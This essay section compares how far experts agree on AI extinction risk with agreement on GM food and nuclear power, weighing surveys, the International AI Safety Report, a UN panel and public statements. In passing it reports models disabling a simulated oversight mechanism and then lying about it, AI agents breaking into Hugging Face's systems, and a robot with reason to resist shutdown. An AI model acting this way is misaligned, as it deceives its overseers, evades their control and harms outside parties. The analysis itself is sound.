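Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk rested partly on an expectation of slow AI progress, and the accuracy check showed that progress has been faster than they expected. They said that advanced AI by 2070 would raise their estimate of extinction by 2100 to about 1%. Someone who trusted them in 2022 therefore has a reason to move from 0.38% towards 1%, but this evidence gives no reason to go as far as the specialists' 6%.

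Forecasters may still be underestimating AI. In spring 2026, LEAP's panellists predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed and with more than seven months of the year left, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

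The next large batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for early warnings about superhuman AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

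## How AI experts' answers change with who is asked and how

Other surveys of AI experts conflict with the 5% median for extinction or a similar outcome much less than they appear to, because they used different questions and sampled different groups. In one, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry. In another, the median for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25%. A panel of risk specialists gave most of the dangers it considered at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

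### The one thing that most worries researchers

The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The University College London team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020. In June 2024 it emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, offering no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the team analysed answers from only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

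One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" People answered in their own words, and the team sorted the 3,718 replies into 51 categories, with up to three categories for a single reply. These are some of them:

| Greatest worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
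| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3% and the 5% are compatible because they measure different things. The survey of AI authors asked how likely extinction is, while this one asked what worries people most. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The replies don't contradict the 5% median, because they don't show that most researchers think extinction is almost impossible.

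Researchers can also take a problem seriously even when few of them name it as their greatest worry. Only 4.0% named privacy, but when the same researchers picked from a list of ways AI could harm people, the use of data without consent was among their top three choices. The replies were split among so many categories that even the most common worry got only about a tenth of them.

The result also depends on how the team drew the categories. Many accounts of how AI could cause extinction begin with a failure of alignment or control, which the team counted separately from existential risk. The categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. The true combined share is lower if some replies fell into more than one of these four. But some people who wrote about malicious use may have been thinking of engineered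 pandemics or other mass killing.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their data only partly support this. Extinction isn't the first thing most AI researchers think of, and more of them named hype than extinction as a worry. But 51% also agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The questionnaire didn't define AGI, but the term usually means AI that can match people at most mental work, which would hardly be a normal technology. Researchers who didn't think AGI inevitable were also more likely to name hype (10%, compared with 2% of those who did).

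The team criticises surveys that ask for probabilities for hiding researchers' uncertainty and the variety of their views. This is a fair criticism of quoting a median by itself, but the individual answers to the survey of AI authors show the variety clearly. The question about the greatest worry can't distinguish a researcher who thinks extinction is impossible from one who gives it a 10% chance and worries more about jobs. Both kinds of survey show that the field is divided. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same data from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, lists as its first finding that researchers "do not speak with one voice".

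### People who work on preventing extinction

The median of 25% comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the effort to prevent human extinction and similar disasters. In February 2026 the organisers asked the people due to attend how likely it was that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers. The mean was 34%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI authors.

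Selection would produce high estimates here whatever the true risk is. Someone who looks into extinction and puts the chance at one in a thousand will probably work on something else. The people who stay are mostly those who found the arguments convincing, and the organisers then invited the leaders among them. Some also read other attendees' essays before answering. A poll showing that nearly all priests believe in God would likewise be weak evidence that God exists.

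This doesn't show that the 59 are wrong. They have probably thought about the question far more than most of the AI authors, only 10% of whom had thought "a great deal" about the effects of machines smarter than humans. But their 25% can't represent the opinion of AI experts in general, and people who quote it should say who gave it.

The estimate also covers causes other than AI, such as nuclear war and pandemics, because the question named no cause. One respondent attributed most of their estimate to events such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% and thought a permanent loss of human power might not be bad. Another said they wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if AI was in charge but people's considered preferences still had a major influence.

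Even this group disagreed widely, though its members belonged to the same small community, shared many friends and had read many of the same things. The highest answer was 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

### Familiarity with safety research

AI researchers who don't specialise in the danger may be less worried than those who do because they haven't studied it. Field (2025) investigated this possibility in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses. Two-thirds of the sample were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Only about 9%, or roughly ten people, were safety researchers, and most of them had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the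 study.

Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. This claim is central to many arguments that AI could be dangerous, yet 63% of participants had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. All participants knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms.

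People who knew less about safety ideas were less worried. Of those who knew little about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 41% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15% of those who knew it well or fairly well. The less familiar people were with instrumental convergence, the more they tended to agree that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. But the correlation was only −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in this belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

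Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. This is plausible for some people, since they can't easily have good reasons to reject an argument they haven't heard. For example, safety researchers have discussed the objection "we can just turn it off" at length.

The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The safety researchers in the sample, for example, chose their field, and their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 among academics. Even ten people who worry much more and have read much more about the dangers than everyone else could produce most of a correlation as weak as −0.23.

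Sceptics can also use the ignorance argument against the most worried participants, who knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others did. A critic could say, on the same kind of evidence, that they are worried because they don't understand how AI systems work.

As a more direct test, Field ran an experiment within the survey, randomly assigning each participant one of four short texts to read. In one, the AI researcher Stuart Russell explained the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. Two others warned about the future in different ways. The fourth, included for comparison, was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

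The survey was a weak test of whether unfamiliarity is the main reason for scepticism. Only 87 people reached the final part, about 22 for each text, so only a large effect would have stood out. A few minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for knowing a subject. The eight-week debate in 2023 is better evidence, because sceptics and concerned participants understood each other's arguments and still ended up far apart. Ignorance can't explain that disagreement, though it may explain why some researchers aren't worried.

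Field also found that 77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people overstate those risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of participants must have agreed with both statements. People can think researchers should be concerned about a risk without thinking it is large, so the 77% figure does not show a consensus on how large the risks are.

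### Catastrophe within five years

The highest short-term numbers come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24 kinds, ranging from discrimination to weapons. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that the world carries on as usual and then assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

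On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if things carry on as usual. With precautions, five risks stayed above 10%.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
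| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% |

The threshold for "catastrophe" is much lower here than in the forecasting panels. More than a million deaths would qualify, while the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires about 800 million. Damage of more than $100 billion would also qualify, even if nobody died, and $100 billion is less than a thousandth of annual world economic output. Harms without a dollar value, such as a total surveillance state, could count too.

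In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, and superforecasters put it at 0.01%. The Delphi study attributes the gap between these figures and its own partly to the different thresholds for a catastrophe. Its $100 billion threshold was also used in the institute's question about a smaller disaster, which the median expert gave a 62% chance of happening by 2050. The two groups of experts may therefore disagree less about the next few years than their estimates for a "catastrophe" suggest.

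The Delphi percentages are averages, and the experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes. A minority of experts who gave high answers could therefore account for much of a 10% average.

Combining the risks would also be a mistake. If 18 independent dangers each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, warns against this kind of calculation because the categories overlap. For instance, an attack with a biological weapon built using AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

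The averages may be too high. On average, experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people. It is hard to see how either would do $100 billion of damage or worse by 2030. Some experts may have put a few percentage points on every level of harm because it was on the form.

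Recruitment may have raised the figures further. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. Most of the other participants presumably came through professional networks or a public form on which people nominated themselves. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than other experts. Participants also rated only risks in their own areas, where they may be especially concerned.

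Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group behind the study, said that risks at this level would be intolerable in "other mature areas of technology, such as nuclear power or aviation". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's website, says that most established frameworks for managing risk would reject a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years. The paper supports this by citing guidelines from two US agencies that manage dams.

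Thompson's comparison holds for deaths. On the official estimates, no nuclear accident has come close to killing a million people, and no regulator would license a reactor with a 10% chance of doing so. The comparison is much less clear for financial costs. Chernobyl and Fukushima each probably cost more than $100 billion. Two such accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years would imply roughly a 19% chance of another within five years at the world's 417 reactors. The real risk is presumably lower now, but the record of an industry that many experts consider very safe doesn't clearly pass the test Thompson sets for AI. The nuclear figure is based on accidents that happened, while the AI figures are a panel's judgements.

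### Whether the public fears AI less than experts do

Surveys mostly show that experts see less danger in AI in general than the public does, but the argument from consistency depends on their seeing more. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 9% of researchers thought that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics. The comparison is loose because the researchers came from 92 countries, but the team found no substantial differences between researchers in Britain and the rest.

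McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison for Pew Research Center in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. In 2024 they asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States many of the same questions. They found the experts through lists of speakers and authors at 21 AI conferences.

| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
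| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years | 20% | 35% |
| AI is unlikely to cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years | 46% | 18% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| AI will have a negative effect on elections | 61% | 50% |

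The experts were less worried than the public about AI as a whole, but they were somewhat more pessimistic about its effect on elections and roughly as worried about inaccurate information. The public was also less sure of its views, with 14% unable to say whether AI would cause major harm, compared with 4% of experts.

The experts' figures describe only those who replied, and they depend on the mix of people in the sample. Of the male experts, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 36% of the female experts. The overall figure was 56% because most of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%. That is still far above the public's 17%, so the larger share of men among the experts explains only a small part of the gap between experts and the public.

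None of these questions mentions extinction, and "major harm to humans" is vague. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a precisely defined disaster, the public's median estimate was well below the experts'. So the public seems to have a worse opinion of AI than experts do, but to think a specific disaster is less likely.

One explanation is that many experts expect AI to do both great good and great harm. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Someone with that view can say that the benefits outweigh the risks and still think the risks are very serious. Members of the public who see little benefit can say that the risks outweigh the benefits even if they think the risks are modest. In Britain, 36% of the public thought AI could have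 no positive effect on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of the researchers.

Whether experts are more worried than the public therefore depends on which experts one means. The leaders at the February summit almost certainly are more worried. The typical AI researcher is more optimistic about AI than the typical member of the public, so someone who deferred to AI researchers about its overall effects would probably become less worried.

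Deferring to experts over the public needn't mean less AI regulation. McClain and colleagues asked both groups whether they were more concerned that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Among experts, 56% said not far enough and 28% said too far. Among the public, the figures were 58% and 21%.

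## The International AI Safety Report and public statements by AI scientists

The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent in AI to the National Academies' consensus report on GM crops. An interim edition came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

### Who commissions and writes the report

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to develop a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI. The British government, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal to deliver it, according to the government's web page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, has chaired every edition of the report. The UK's AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat.

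Governments choose the members of the report's advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States had a nominee from its Department of Commerce in 2025 but isn't on the 2026 list. A separate team of more than 30 writers, led by Bengio, decides what the report includes after receiving comments from senior advisers, civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

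The National Academies committee had to agree on its conclusions, but the AI report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor, or even of Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for it. So it would be wrong to say that all of its 100 or so experts endorse a given sentence.

The report's writers and advisers include people who disagree with each other. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who both warn that AI could cause human extinction, as well as Thomas Dietterich, who objected to the questions in the survey of AI authors, and Arvind Narayanan, who argued in a 2025 essay with Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to unfold. Kapoor is one of the report's writers.

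### What the 2026 edition treats as settled

Bengio and colleagues report "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings that AI's capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated, that the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and that the methods for managing those risks are improving but still insufficient. They also treat some harms as well documented, such as the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake sexual images, though nobody has good figures on how common these are.

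The contributors disagree about how fast AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether safeguards will be adequate. According to the report, progress by 2030 could plausibly stall, continue or accelerate dramatically. The report also describes a split among economists over whether AI will significantly reduce wages and employment. Most of the agreement is therefore about current AI, but the argument for treating extinction as a priority depends on how AI develops.

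### Loss of control in three editions

The report discusses extinction mainly in its section on loss of control, which it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, some experts take seriously the possibility that losing control could push humanity to the margins or even wipe it out. Experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is. Some find it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences could be so severe. The section doesn't give a probability.

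Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: whether AI systems will become capable of undermining human control, whether they will tend to do so, and whether people will deploy them in settings that give them the opportunity. Laboratory experiments provide some evidence on the first two. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In another experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, so it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. The report concludes that this evidence is not yet enough to show whether such behaviours would lead to a loss of control in more capable systems.

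The report's evidence that experts disagree about loss of control comes from two existing surveys, Grace's and Field's, so its statement doesn't independently confirm their findings. It also gives only one sentence to the sceptics' reasons, which are that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Two of the four works it cites for this view are reviews of sceptical arguments.

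The table compares this edition with *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) and the first full edition, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*.

| Edition | AI systems at the time | Likelihood of losing control of future systems |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | Broad agreement that they pose no significant risk of loss of control | Experts disagree, and have no agreed method for assessing it |
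| January 2025 | Broad consensus that they lack the necessary capabilities | Opinion on the next several years varies greatly: implausible, likely, or modest but worth attention |
| February 2026 | Early signs of relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control | Opinion varies greatly: implausible, or likely enough to merit attention |

Agreement about the likelihood of loss of control hasn't visibly grown. The 2026 edition no longer mentions a group who think it is likely, but it has also dropped the reference to the next several years, and nothing in it suggests that those experts changed their minds. The 2025 contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", while the 2026 contributors emphasise convergence. But the findings they converge on are so general that someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and someone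 who puts it at 50% could both accept all of them.

The agreement that current systems can't escape human control also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May 2026, METR put that task length at about three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

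### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and don't represent governments, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

The panel released that report on 1 July 2026. It covers seven areas, including the economy, security and human rights. Its central warning, according to the panel's web page, is that safeguards are failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio says that science can't currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. Many sceptics could accept that statement, because it would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were one in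 a thousand or one in two.

The panel's first thematic brief followed on 21 September and covers an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed this came together in a real system rather than a laboratory. These are essentially the three factors in the International AI Safety Report. The brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

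The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report define loss of control differently. The panel's definition requires only that people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, while the report's requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. An incident that people end after a few days could meet the panel's definition but wouldn't meet the report's.

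Some AI researchers reject the panel's interpretation of the incident. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the brief presents a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects the proven remedy of corporate liability. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, similarly objects that the Preliminary Report's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. The panel accepts part of this criticism, since its press release describes the immediate lesson as one of neglected basic cybersecurity. The two explanations are compatible, because a company can be careless about security and also train agents that break rules.

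Bengio leads or co-leads both the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, so the two are not independent. He is also the first-named author of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which says that experts have no consensus on the likelihood of loss of control and quotes the International AI Safety Report as its source. Bengio is one of the most prominent scientists warning about extinction, but the documents he leads report that experts disagree. That is some evidence that he hasn't used them just to promote his own view.

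### The statements of 2023 and 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 300 people had signed when it came out, according to Fortune (2023). They included Bengio, Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says the center verified signatures by email or personal contact.

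The sentence doesn't specify how likely extinction is, when it might happen or how AI would cause it, so people with very different estimates could honestly sign it. This probably helped the organisers attract so many prominent people, but it also means the signatures aren't evidence for any particular estimate. Hinton gave his own estimate to the BBC in December 2024, a 10–20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years.

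The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a more demanding statement in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed, as did politicians, actors and religious leaders. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed in 2023, weren't among the initial signatories.

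The 2025 statement makes a policy demand, so a refusal to sign is weak evidence of a person's view of the risk. A researcher might think extinction is quite possible and still oppose a ban because they think it couldn't be enforced. The condition for lifting the ban also places the burden of proof on developers, since disagreement among experts is enough to keep the ban in place even if most of them think superintelligence would be safe.

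### Scientists who reject the concern

The best-known opponent is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. In October 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told The Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He left Meta around the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which aims to develop a different kind of AI from today's chatbots.

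LeCun has three main reasons. He thinks large language models can't reach human-level intelligence by getting larger, because they don't properly understand the physical world and can't plan well. He also argues that the desire to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species, not from intelligence, so a very intelligent machine needn't have it. Finally, he expects engineers to make advanced AI safe gradually, by building in objectives and guardrails, much as they made jet engines reliable.

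The first reason is less reassuring than it was in 2024. Language models may still be poor at understanding the physical world, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to understand it. Even if LeCun is right about the limits of language models, his own company is trying to build AI that would overcome them.

The usual reply to his second reason is that an AI could resist human control without wanting power. In Russell's example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". Some mathematical models support this argument. However, the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report points out that important ones falsely assume that all the ways an AI could generalise from its training are equally likely. These models show that an AI with the wrong goals could have a reason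 to resist control, but not how often training will produce such an AI.

The coin experiment is a problem for LeCun's third reason because it shows that training can instil a goal nobody intended. LeCun could answer that he wants engineers to specify objectives explicitly instead of relying on training to instil them. No one knows whether engineers can do that for a very capable system.

Other scientists are unconcerned for different reasons. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, has argued that AI could displace humanity and that "we should not resist succession". Counting both Sutton and LeCun as sceptics would hide their disagreement about what to expect.

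### How much a list of signatures can show

The 2023 statement shows that some people who know a lot about AI are concerned about extinction. Its signatories include Hinton and Bengio, who helped invent the technology, and people who run the companies that develop it. Expertise is a good reason to examine the arguments of both the signatories and LeCun, who disagrees with them.

The list of signatories can't show what share of the field agrees with the statement. Grace's team started from a list of about 21,800 AI authors, and the first 300 or so signatories would make up only 1.4% of that list even if all of them were on it. The other 98.6% didn't necessarily disagree, since many may never have had the chance to sign before the statement came out.

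The statement denying a scientific consensus on GM safety also had more than 300 signatories, yet 88% of the AAAS members in Pew's survey called GM food safe. A list that long can therefore come from a small minority. The AI signatories appear less isolated, because 47% of respondents in the survey of AI authors put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more.

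## What makes expert agreement stronger or weaker across the cases

The table compares the eight cases. The AAAS survey takes up two rows because it covered both GM food and nuclear power.

| Claim judged | Experts | Instrument | Evidence | Agreement | Main dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM food is generally safe to eat | 3,748 AAAS members | Opinion survey | Members' own views, mostly second-hand | 88% | 11% said it was generally unsafe |
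| The US should build more nuclear plants | The same members | Opinion survey | The same | 65% | 33% were opposed |
| GM crops on sale are no riskier to health than conventional crops | National Academies committee | Consensus report | Chemical tests, feeding trials, livestock records, disease statistics | The committee and many other scientific bodies | Critics who call the evidence too thin |
| Nuclear power has done little harm for the electricity it produces | UNSCEAR, WHO, the EU's research service | Official reviews | Accident records, radiation studies | Broad on observed harm, weak on low doses | Critics who project far more Chernobyl deaths |
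| A US reactor core melts about once in 20,000 reactor-years | Rasmussen's team | Risk model | Failure rates of parts, but no meltdowns | Wide on the method, little on the number | Lewis's reviewers, who thought the error bounds far too narrow |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 1,321 AI authors | Probability estimates | Personal judgement | Median 5%, middle 90% from 0% to 70% | Researchers who reject the question |
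| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | 29 AI specialists, 88 superforecasters | Probability estimates after debate | Judgement and written arguments | Medians of 3% and 0.38% | Each group disagrees with the other |
| The greatest worry about AI | 3,718 AI researchers | Open survey question | Personal opinion | No worry appeared in more than 11% of replies | Leaders of efforts to prevent extinction |
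| Whether people could lose control of AI | Writers of the International AI Safety Report | Expert report | Laboratory experiments, surveys | Broad on current AI, little on future AI | LeCun and others who doubt the danger |

Experts agree more about GM food and nuclear power's record than about AI. But the strongest agreement is about products that people have used for decades, while most of the AI questions are about systems that nobody has built yet.

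### Asking the same kind of question

AI experts would also agree about how much harm their technology has done so far, since none of them thinks AI has already killed a tenth of humanity. The difference in agreement between the three fields must therefore come from questions about the future, and on those questions experts on GM crops and nuclear power agree less than the table suggests.

The National Academies committee's finding on health covers little beyond herbicide-resistant and insect-resistant crops. By 2015, farmers were also growing crops with other traits, such as virus resistance or less browning in apples and potatoes, but the committee noted that these occupied relatively few hectares. Newer methods were also arriving, including genome editing and RNA interference, which reduces the activity of chosen genes. Hilbeck and colleagues point out that most national authorities avoid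 blanket statements about GM safety. The committee's position on future crops is similar, since it wanted regulators to look at each new plant's characteristics.

The committee was also more cautious about ecology than about food safety. Pew didn't ask AAAS members about environmental effects, so there is no figure to compare with the 88%.

Nobody can yet check predictions about buried nuclear waste, as with AI catastrophe, but rare nuclear accidents are an even better comparison. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study seems to have underestimated the frequency of billion-dollar accidents by a factor of about 100. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. An error and a disagreement aren't directly comparable, but the figures suggest that nuclear engineers weren't much better than AI forecasters at estimating the risk of a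 disaster without precedent.

Uncertainty matters less for nuclear power than for AI. Nuclear power comes out far safer than coal on every projection of Chernobyl deaths, including Greenpeace's, so experts can disagree about the death toll and still agree that nuclear power is safer. No similar conclusion about AI holds whether the chance of extinction is 0% or 70%. The contrast between nuclear power and AI therefore remains, though it is smaller than the one between "GM food is safe" and "AI might kill everyone".

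### What most AI researchers would accept

Agreement about AI grows when the claim is weaker. The next table takes its figures from three surveys of AI researchers.

| Claim | Survey | Share who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits at least balance its risks | O'Donovan and colleagues | 87% |
| AI spreading false information deserves substantial or extreme concern | Grace and colleagues | 86% |
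| Some leading AI systems in 2043 are likely to find unexpected ways to achieve goals | Grace and colleagues | 82% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Field | 77% |
| The chance of extinction or disempowerment is at least 1% | Grace and colleagues | 75% or more |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | Grace and colleagues | 70% |
| The chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome is at least 5% | Grace and colleagues | 58% |
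| The chance of extinction or disempowerment is at least 10% | Grace and colleagues | 47% |
| The chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome is at least 25% | Grace and colleagues | About 10% |

The two AI claims that come closest to the 88% agreement on GM food are that AI's benefits at least balance its risks and that false information is a serious concern, neither of which is about extinction.

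The 1% row is inferred, because Grace and colleagues published only the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, not the percentiles themselves. For "future AI advances" the median is 5% and the distance is 19 points, so the 75th percentile must lie between 19% and 24%. People tend to give round numbers, so it is almost certainly 20%, which puts the 25th percentile at 1%. At least three-quarters of respondents therefore gave 1% or more. By the same reasoning, the middle half of answers runs from 1% to 30% for the question about human inability to control AI. For the question limited to the next 100 years, the distance is 19.9 points, so the middle half probably runs from 0.1% to 20%.

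Kauk found that the 5th percentile for "future AI advances" was 0%, so the share of AI authors who put the risk at 1% or more is between 75% and roughly 95%. The 88% who called GM food safe falls inside that range, so we can't tell from the published summaries whether "at least 1%" has as much support. The individual answers are public, so anyone could count them to find out.

Other gaps are harder to fill, such as how many researchers would put the chance of extinction alone at 1% or more. Most superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 below 1%, with a median of 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 summary gives the median forecasts for catastrophe but not how much the experts differed.

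Agreement also means little when the claim is very weak. For example, nearly every nuclear engineer would accept that a severe accident is possible. "At least 1%" is a more substantial claim, because a 1% chance of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future, would be a very large risk by the standards of any other industry. A person can agree that "safety research deserves more priority" without accepting any particular probability.

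AI researchers also disagree about whether AI will try to gain power, which matters for the argument about extinction. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Most respondents expected some systems to behave in surprising ways, but they were divided on whether any would "take actions to attain power", the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance.

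### Five reasons for the difference

Five things seem to explain most of the difference: whether there is a record of outcomes, whether experts share a method of estimation, whether it is clear who the experts are, how independent they are of industry, and how precise the question is.

Research on radiation gives the best evidence that a record of observed outcomes matters to expert agreement. The same scientists study high and low doses, using the same units and similar methods. They agree down to about the dose below which health effects can no longer be observed. Participants in the 2022 tournament similarly agreed closely on the risk of extinction from natural causes but not on the risk from AI.

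A shared method makes differences between experts easier to explain, even when the method may be wrong. The Chernobyl Forum, WHO and Cardis's team all relied on the disputed linear no-threshold model, so readers can see why their projections differ. For AI, Grace and colleagues write that there are "no established methods" of making such judgments well. Forecasters can extrapolate trends, look for similar events in history, build economic models or reason about what an intelligent agent would want. Two forecasters who use different methods have no common calculation to check for errors.

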